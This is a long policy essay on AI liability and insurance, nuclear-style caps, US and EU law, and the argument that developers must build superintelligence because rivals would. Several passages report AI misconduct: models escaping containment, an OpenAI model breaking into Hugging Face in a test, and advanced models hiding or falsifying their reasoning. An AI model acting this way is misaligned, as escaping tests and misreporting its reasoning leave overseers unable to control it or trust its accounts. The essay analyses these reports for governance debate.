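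Ketan Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, warns that fear of lawsuits may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. Society relies on those companies to discover the risks, so he calls liability on its own "in certain respects perverse". The effect should be weaker under strict liability, since a company that must pay regardless of fault gains less by staying ignorant. But internal documents could still help a victim prove causation or justify punitive damages. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* warns that judges without technical expertise could steer AI development in unintended ways.

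Full liability could also slow useful innovation by making companies too cautious about fairly safe products. Suppose a medical model would cause $20 billion of expected harm and do $100 billion of good, of which its developer would earn $10 billion. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would cancel the project, although the world would be $80 billion better off with the model. The part of a product's value that its seller doesn't earn is an externality too, and it could be very large for a cure for ageing. Governments can correct for it with prizes or research funding while keeping developers liable.

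### Compulsory insurance

Under several American proposals, licensed private auditors would check the most advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire such auditors. Weil (2026) objects in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that developers would usually choose and pay their own auditors. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers of securities could shop around for a generous rating.

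Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates the danger loses money, so it has a reason to inspect carefully. Similarly, fire insurers were losing money on electrical fires in 1894, so they backed the testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories.

Insurance also gives a company a reason to prevent losses larger than its wealth. Suppose a developer owns $1 billion and has a 1% yearly chance of causing $10 billion of harm. Without insurance, it expects to lose $10 million a year. A precaution that costs $40 million a year and halves the risk would save it only $5 million, so the developer does not buy it. If the law requires $10 billion of cover, a fair premium is $100 million a year. The precaution now saves $50 million in premiums, so the developer buys it.

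The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay, while insurers would assess the technology. Weil expects insurers to charge more for systems that are hard to evaluate, which would reward developers for being open. He answers the objection that nobody has the data to set a price by saying that insurers covered satellite launches and nuclear reactors before either had a record of losses.

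But an insurer can go bankrupt too. If it has $50 billion, it loses no more in a disaster that does $10 trillion in damage than in one that does $50 billion, so its premiums need not reflect the difference. Weil accepts that his scheme covers only harms that private capital can pay for. For larger ones, he suggests making every leading developer liable for a share of the damages from a catastrophe that any of them causes. That would make more money available to pay each judgment and give companies a reason to watch their rivals, but it could also bankrupt a careful company for harm that a careless one caused.

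Insurance also works as regulation only if courts hold developers liable and insurers inspect them. LawAI points out that a developer that courts never make pay has nothing to insure, so premiums reflect risk only where developers face real liability. In cyber insurance, insurers mostly did not inspect, even though they had money at stake. CSIS cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, enforced their security requirements inconsistently, and routinely reimbursed ransoms, which arguably financed more attacks.

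### How insurers responded in 2025 and 2026

Most insurers have so far tried to avoid AI. In 2025 W.R. Berkley introduced an exclusion for several kinds of liability policy that Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) calls absolute. According to CSIS, its wording applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover merely because a plaintiff alleges that AI was used. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026 (Big “I”, *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*). By April, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage. Insurers might not use the exclusions, however, and AIG said it had no current plans to.

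Insurers fear that one mistake in a widely used model could cause thousands of claims at once. They can normally pay for one burnt warehouse out of the premiums of a thousand others, but they can't if all the warehouses burn on the same day. Insurers also can't easily see how their customers use AI. Specialist policies typically pay at most $25 million to $50 million. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover in 2025, a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in one copyright settlement. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that coverage limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if the industry coordinates, but treats catastrophic risk as a separate problem.

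| What | Amount |
|---|---|
| Largest specialist AI policies | $50 million |
| OpenAI's reported cover | $300 million |
| Most the American nuclear industry must pay for an accident at one reactor | $16.3 billion |
| Yearly cap on payouts under the US terrorism insurance programme | $100 billion |
| Estimated cost of Covid-19 to the United States | $16 trillion |
| Expected loss from a 1% chance of killing all Americans | $34 trillion |

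AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds to cover losses too large for insurers. Investors put up money in advance, earn interest on it and lose it if a specified disaster happens, so the money is available when victims need it. But investors would have no reason to demand more interest for the risk of human extinction, since they would not be alive to feel the loss, so the bonds' price would not measure that risk.

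### Pricing disasters that have not happened

The terrorism insurance programme began in 2002, after the September 11 attacks made insurers unwilling to cover terrorism. Insurers must offer the cover and pay the first part of any claims, and the federal government pays most of the rest above a threshold. It then recovers some or all of its money through surcharges on later premiums.

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) want to copy one part of this programme for AI. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail, and insurers must estimate what it would cost them and the government. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. The estimated losses from an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, exceeded $240 billion. The whole programme costs the government $4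 million to $7 million a year.

A scenario for AI might involve an engineered pandemic or the collapse of a payment system. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that analysts tend to infer future risks only from past ones, so they never list many of the disasters whose probability they should estimate. Inventing scenarios systematically would help fill in the list, and might suggest countermeasures even if the estimates of damage were poor. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, had already worked out the theory with other co-authors.

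The proposal is cheap and seems worth trying. However, the yearly exercise estimates only how much a disaster would cost, and expected harm also depends on how likely the disaster is. Insurers can estimate the cost of a ruined port from the value of its cranes and cargo, but they have no comparable way to estimate the chance that people lose control of a superintelligence.

### The nuclear precedent

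The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped what American nuclear companies would have to pay for an accident, because investors would not build reactors without a limit. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains the current arrangement. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If damage exceeds that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors pay up to $158 million per reactor, which adds $15 billion. A 5% surcharge brings the total to about $16.3 billion. Above that, Congress decides whether to pay, though the Act does not specify a source of funds, and victims bear any losses Congress does not cover.

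In return for the cap on their liability, nuclear operators must give up most of their legal defences after a severe radioactive release, so victims get paid without a long argument about fault. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, well within the first layer of insurance. No American nuclear accident has yet led to claims that reached the cap.

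The 2011 Fukushima disaster involved three reactors and cost the public more than $90 billion. The American liability limit for three reactors at one site would be $47.8 billion, a little over half that amount. Critics call the cap a subsidy because nuclear companies do not pay to insure against the worst accidents. Supporters answer that without the cap, victims might have no guaranteed compensation.

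If AI had the same liability cap as nuclear power, the cap would cover about a thousandth of a loss as large as that from Covid-19. CSIS, which favours a layered government backstop, warns that the nuclear model does not fit AI well. Reactors are few and have known locations and a single regulator, whereas a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of unrelated businesses. This difference matters less for the gravest risks, because only a handful of companies could build a superintelligence, and a pool like the nuclear one could include them all. The cap is the part of the nuclear model that lawmakers should be most reluctant to copy, because it reduces a company's incentive to prevent the most serious accidents.

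### The law in the United States and Europe

American victims currently rely mainly on ordinary state law about negligence and defective products. Courts have not fully settled whether a chatbot counts as a product. In Garcia v. Character.AI, which concerned a teenager's suicide, the court let a product liability claim against the developer go ahead (UIC Law Library, *AI as a Product*). Businesses that use AI have less protection because their contracts can limit what they recover. OpenAI's standard terms cap a business customer's recovery at its last 12 months of fees, so a firm that pays $100,000 a year and loses $5 million gets at most $100,000. Those terms do not bind bystanders, who have not agreed to them.

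Several federal proposals would make developers more liable:

- The AI LEAD Act would let people sue over defective design and failure to warn, according to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025).
- A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, as reported by Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.
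- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were also discussing a duty to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophes. Their draft would override state AI laws, so it might weaken liability if victims could not sue under the new duty. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, plan bills that may clarify when AI companies are responsible for harm, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

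Other proposals would shield developers from liability. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have covered incidents that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage. It would have protected developers that published a safety plan and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, reports that OpenAI backed the bill as a way to reduce serious risks while still getting the technology to people, and that Anthropic opposed it. Under the bill, a developer could have owed less for doing more harm. At the usual value of $10 million per life, a careless developer whose model killed 99 people could have owed $990 million, while one whose model killed 100 could have owed nothing. California's SB 813, which failed in 2026, would have offered a shield to developers that met the standards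 of an accredited private body.

The European Commission planned a law to help victims of AI claim compensation but withdrew it in 2025. In 2024, the EU revised its rules on defective products to include software and AI. The new rules apply to products sold from 9 December 2026 and do not require victims to prove carelessness. Victims must normally prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury, though courts can presume either when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. A developer can usually escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This is a large gap for AI, which its own makers do not fully understand. Law professor Andrea Bertolini, quoted by CSIS, thinks the reform keeps the limitations that made the old rules ineffective.

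### Harms that money cannot repair

| Harm | Can money make up for it? | Who could pay? |
|---|---|---|
| A hacked company loses $20 million | Yes | The developer or its insurer |
| An engineered pandemic costs trillions and kills a million people | Partly, for the survivors | Mostly governments, and so the survivors themselves |
| Everyone dies | No | Nobody |

Liability works best in the first row. In the second, it can compensate some of the victims, and shared liability or a government backstop can compensate more. In the third, victims cannot be compensated afterwards, and paying people in advance could not replace their consent.

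Liability can still reduce the risk of extinction indirectly, because some precautions prevent both small and large disasters. Weil's examples are better security against model theft, stronger containment and closer monitoring of agents. Suppose such a measure would prevent $6 billion of ordinary losses and also halve the chance of extinction. A fully liable company would pay $5 billion for it to avoid the ordinary losses. It would not pay $7 billion, even though the measure would be worth far more than that to the public. Near-miss damages would close part of this gap, but only if near misses occurred.

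Weil argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability most directly addresses the central problem, that developers impose risks on other people. Ramakrishnan and two co-authors had given liability a subsidiary role, filling gaps until governments regulate. Weil has the better argument for harms that companies and insurers can pay for, because liability rewards any precaution that works, including ones no regulator has thought of. Ramakrishnan and co-authors have the better argument for extinction, because a government that wants to keep that risk below a limit has to be able to block a launch.

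## The argument that someone else would build it anyway

No government can at present stop every developer in the world from launching a superintelligence, and some developers treat this as a reason to build one themselves. Their argument has five steps:

1. If we do not build advanced AI, somebody else will, about as soon.
2. We would build it more safely than they would.
3. So our taking part lowers the total catastrophe probability, even if our own system is dangerous.
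4. People may take part in something dangerous if doing so lowers the total danger.
5. Therefore we may build advanced AI.

The philosopher Bernard Williams attacked the fourth step in 1973 with the example of George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons. A weapons laboratory offers George a job, and if he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Williams thought George could rightly refuse, because each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves. That responsibility is a weaker reason to refuse when the stakes are this high. A developer who actually lowered the chance of everyone's death by five percentage points would save 415 million lives on average, and refusing just to avoid taking part would be hard to defend. Such a developer could also answer the complaint about consent, since people who never agreed to a risk would still prefer a smaller one.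 Most of the dispute is therefore about whether the first three steps are true.

### An example with three developers

Suppose three developers are equally likely to launch the first superintelligence, and that system alone determines what happens afterwards. Each developer thinks its own system would have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and each rival's system a 20% chance.

| Who builds | Catastrophe probability, as each developer sees it |
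|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% |
| Only this developer | 5% |
| Only its two rivals | 20% |
| All three | 15% |

The last figure, 15%, is the average of 5%, 20% and 20%. Joining lowers the risk from 20% to 15%, so each developer joins. All three then build at a 15% risk, although each would have preferred that nobody did. Together they have raised the risk from zero to 15%, yet each can say that it lowered the risk by five percentage points. That claim is correct if the developer takes the other two's decisions as given, which is how a company measures its own marginal risk.

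Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* has a simpler case. Two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed the victim. Neither gunman changed whether the victim died, but Parfit thought both acted wrongly because together they killed someone.

The true risk is probably above 15%, because the three developers can't all be safer than one another. If each is right about its rivals' risk, every system has a 20% risk and joining did not reduce it.

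Being safer than one's rivals also isn't enough if later systems are dangerous too. Suppose two rivals together create a 20% risk and a newcomer's system adds an independent 5% risk. The total rises to 1 − 0.80 × 0.95, or 24%. To lower the total to 15%, the newcomer's example would have to cut the rivals' risk to about 10.5%.

A developer who cared only about the total risk would stop if the other two did, because building alone would raise the risk from zero to 5%. Three such developers would only need to trust each other's promises to stop. In Charles Jones's prisoner's dilemma, the developers also want the profits and would keep building after their rivals stopped, so someone would have to enforce an agreement between them.

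If each developer builds AI only because the others will, the claim that someone else would build it anyway is true only because they all believe it. The history of the leading companies somewhat fits this pattern. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They co-founded OpenAI that year. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI, partly over safety, and Musk started xAI in 2023, again promising a safer approach. Each new company gave the existing ones another rival to worry about.

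But if even one developer would build advanced AI regardless, for money or because it thinks the risk is zero, then every other developer is right that someone else would build it. Even so, people can keep building after their reason for doing so no longer applies. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near having one, and Joseph Rotblat was one of very few who left.

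### Anthropic's dropped commitment

Anthropic's first safety policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites a collective action problem as the reason. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.

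In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons:

- Its models had come close to some danger thresholds without clearly crossing them, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act.
- American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- The strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND, for example, considers its highest standard of protection against theft by the most capable states "currently not possible".

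Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive's blunter remark to *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

The old commitment always had an exception. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund trace how it grew. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended the exception to cover ordinary rivals with weaker safeguards. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic keeps its existing safeguards but presents many of the stronger future ones as recommendations for the whole industry.

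Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will wait until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained or no longer believes its lead is significant. If all its competitors have strong safety measures, it will match them before going ahead. It makes no such promise for a close race against a careless rival, which is when the argument that someone else would build it anyway applies.

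The policy has some safeguards against abuse of that argument. If a comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to proceed, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report that justifies the decision. The company must also state publicly when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk rivals already create.

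Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to the alternatives. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they thought that keeping the commitment along with its exception would have tempted the company to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules. The Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development encourages companies to loosen their commitments further.

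It was more honest for Anthropic to drop its promise to pause than to keep it without intending to honour it. But Anthropic concedes in its policy that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen". The company gave up the commitment because of a forecast about its rivals, and pausing would have been the best way to test that forecast.

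### Amodei's change of mind about speed

A month before the policy changed, Dario Amodei defended the same forecast in *The Adolescence of Technology*. If one company does not build powerful AI, he wrote, "others will do so nearly as fast", and if all the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. He called stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable" and thought its development could be moderated only slightly. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, replied in *On the Adolescence of Technology* that humanity was about to take a path likely to kill everyone, and that the responsible company was offering to moderate it slightly.

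By September Amodei had changed his mind about speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during a test. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of AI agents could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers learn far more about alignment from current models than they did from those of 2023.

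The plan has three steps. First, companies give independent evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Next, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Governments help with this step because some agreements between competitors raise legal problems. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

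Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's call for restraint. If they meant it, a rival's speed depends partly on what everyone else does, and nobody should treat it as fixed. But public approval doesn't commit them to slowing down, and Karpf points out that the company urging restraint was winning the race. A slowdown that froze everyone's position would benefit the leading company, which is a reason to let someone other than Amodei design it.

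*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) added an outline for legislation that includes speed limits on AI systems improving themselves. Amodei still calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". Calling it undesirable goes beyond the argument that someone else would build AI anyway, because a person who built it only for that reason would welcome a halt that everyone observed. Amodei also wants the benefits of AI and believes careful developers can make the risk very small, so he might not stop even if he were shown that rivals would.

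### Critics outside and doubters inside

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety and a broad group of other signatories published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing "to build it first", and of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, the share sale raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and the statement had over 1,000 signatories within a week.

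The signatories include Nate Soares, who wants governments to ban superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, a prominent accelerationist. These two almost certainly disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and a few other signatories run AI companies. So the signatures are good evidence of distrust, but they don't show that the world would be safer without Anthropic. The charge that the company "quietly weakened" its pledges is unfair as a description of the February change, which Anthropic announced and explained. It is a fairer description of the earlier years, when many people thought the pause commitment was binding and, according to Williams and Freund, Anthropic did not correct them.

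Six days later, Mills (2026) published a report that is harder for both leading companies to dismiss. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. Many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. In tests, these models have been difficult or impossible to contain, and researchers told Mills that the most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning or give a false account of it. Some insiders expect to solve the problem, while others want their companies to stop training new models, and several fear executives will put profit first.

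An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company may hold back even when doing so is costly. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

The sources are anonymous, and it is unclear what share of the staff agrees with them. But if their account is right, it weakens the claim that a careful company would build a much safer system. In the three-developer example, if a company that thought its own risk was 5% learns that it is 15%, joining lowers the total only from 20% to 18.3%. Anthropic's reply also counts against a compromise that some insiders favour, in which companies train ever stronger models but keep them in-house. A model that nobody outside the company can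 use may still escape or help to build its successor.

### The race between the United States and China

Governments use the same argument about each other. The Trump administration called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that when the heads of the leading companies met the president in September 2026, the terms were that the companies would press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. Six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary.

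When people apply the argument to rival states, they add a premise. Many Americans would fear a Chinese superintelligence even if it were perfectly safe, because the Chinese government could use it to dominate other countries. Amodei gives this as a reason not to stop AI development.

Suppose a government values getting a safe superintelligence first at 100, its rival getting one first at 40, and extinction at 0. The two countries are equally likely to win whether both race or both wait, but if both wait, safety research cuts the risk of extinction to a quarter of what it would be in a race. If one country secretly breaks an agreement to wait, it is certain to win, but the risk is as high as in a race. The table shows the expected value for one of the two countries.

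| Risk of catastrophe in a race | Both race | Both wait | This country cheats | The other country cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56 | 66.5 | 80 | 32 |
| 50% | 35 | 61 | 50 | 20 |

At a 20% risk, both countries do better by waiting than by racing, but each would do better still by cheating. Above about 36%, a country does worse by cheating than by waiting, even if it is never caught. So the more dangerous the two governments think superintelligence is, the less they need to trust each other, though a government that thinks the risk is negligible gains nothing from waiting.

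In January Amodei argued that an agreement would fail because there was no meaningful way to enforce it. On the table's figures, though, timely detection might be enough. If inspectors discover cheating early, the other country resumes its own programme and both are back in a race worth 56, which is less than the 66.5 that the cheating country gave up. That is a good reason to finish the technology for detecting large training runs. Rival states have signed arms treaties before, and nobody has ever controlled a superintelligence, so it seems inconsistent to be hopeful about control but certain that two governments can't agree on limits.

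Amodei's preferred alternative is to deny China advanced chips, which would give democracies a lead of a few years that they could use to build AI more carefully. This needs no agreement with China, but it makes one harder to reach, since China would be accepting limits from a country that is trying to hold it back. The lead reduces the risk only if American companies use it to be more careful.

An American victory wouldn't obviously be a victory for the more careful side either. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives failing grades to China's DeepSeek, America's xAI and France's Mistral. The graders call inadequate safety a global problem, not a regional one. Mistral told Axios that the grading penalises companies that let customers adapt their models and add their own controls.

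Amodei became more open to a halt during 2026. In January, he could not see how anyone would persuade authoritarian countries to stop. His November essay welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In December, he said that a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major powers joined, although he doubted it would last, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers*.

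### What a careful company adds

The best argument for taking part is that it brings influence. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and legislators in California, New York and the EU later required developers to publish such documents. Amodei says hiring also brings influence. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so.

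A company at the frontier can also study the most capable models, which outsiders often can't. If it has a lead, it can give up some of that lead to wait, an option that a company that never joined doesn't have.

Amodei concedes the critics' main point about speed, that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Suppose that in the three-developer example the newcomer's arrival brings every launch forward by six months, leaving less time for safety research. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the total risk is 15.8% instead of 15%, and joining still lowers it. If research cuts the risk by 50% a year, the total is 21.2%, which is higher than if the newcomer had stayed out. So the more someone expects safety research to reduce the risk, the more reason they have to worry about speeding up development.

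Critics also say that a careful company makes a reckless project look respectable. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition*, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, calls Anthropic's reputation a "veneer of safety" that the company used in marketing. A careful company would have this effect even if everyone there were sincere. Talented people who would refuse to work for an openly reckless developer may work for a careful one, and investors and legislators may conclude that someone responsible is in charge. Jacob Coxon's resignation took away a little of that respectability.

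The most worrying problem is that developers estimate their own safety. Suppose a developer has a one-in-three chance of being first and believes its system carries a 5% risk, while its rivals' systems carry 20%. By its own estimates, the total risk is 15%. Gaining a six-month lead would lower that to 5%, and spending the six months on safety research that halves the risk each year would lower it further, to 3.5%. Such a developer will care much more about winning than about waiting. But if its system is really as dangerous as its rivals', getting ahead doesn't lower the risk, while the six months of research would cut it from 20% to 14%. So overconfidence about safety leads to haste, and the people making the estimate own shares that are worth more if they win.

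### Evidence that could settle the question

Researchers could test some of these claims by comparing release dates and training schedules before and after each major launch, though the companies would have to share the schedules. If rivals match each of Anthropic's advances within weeks through their own research, Anthropic's absence would barely have slowed them. If they mostly copy its methods, or rush out their own models in response, its presence brings superintelligence closer.

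If Anthropic influences its rivals, they should change their rules after it does. Rivals copied Anthropic when it tightened its rules, and February 2026 provides a second test. By July companies were retreating from safety pledges, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). This could mean that rivals also follow Anthropic when it loosens its rules, or that all the companies were responding to the same commercial and political pressure. Knowing rivals' private reasons for changing their rules would help to distinguish these explanations.

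A company's claim to be safer than its competitors needs to be judged by people with no stake in the outcome. Independent evaluators with the same access as employees could compare how often each company's models deceive their monitors or escape from tests. They could also report how long each company has delayed its work for safety and how much revenue it has given up. Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly sacrificed revenue and parts of its lead. If evaluators confirmed that the sacrifices were large, the defence would be much stronger than it is when it rests only on the company's word.

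A developer that builds AI only because others would build it anyway should support an enforceable limit on everyone, even if the limit would make it lose first place. Amodei's proposed legislation is some evidence that Anthropic would support such a limit, and his opposition to a general halt is some evidence that it wouldn't. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. It would be easier to hold the company to that if he said in advance which test results would convince him.
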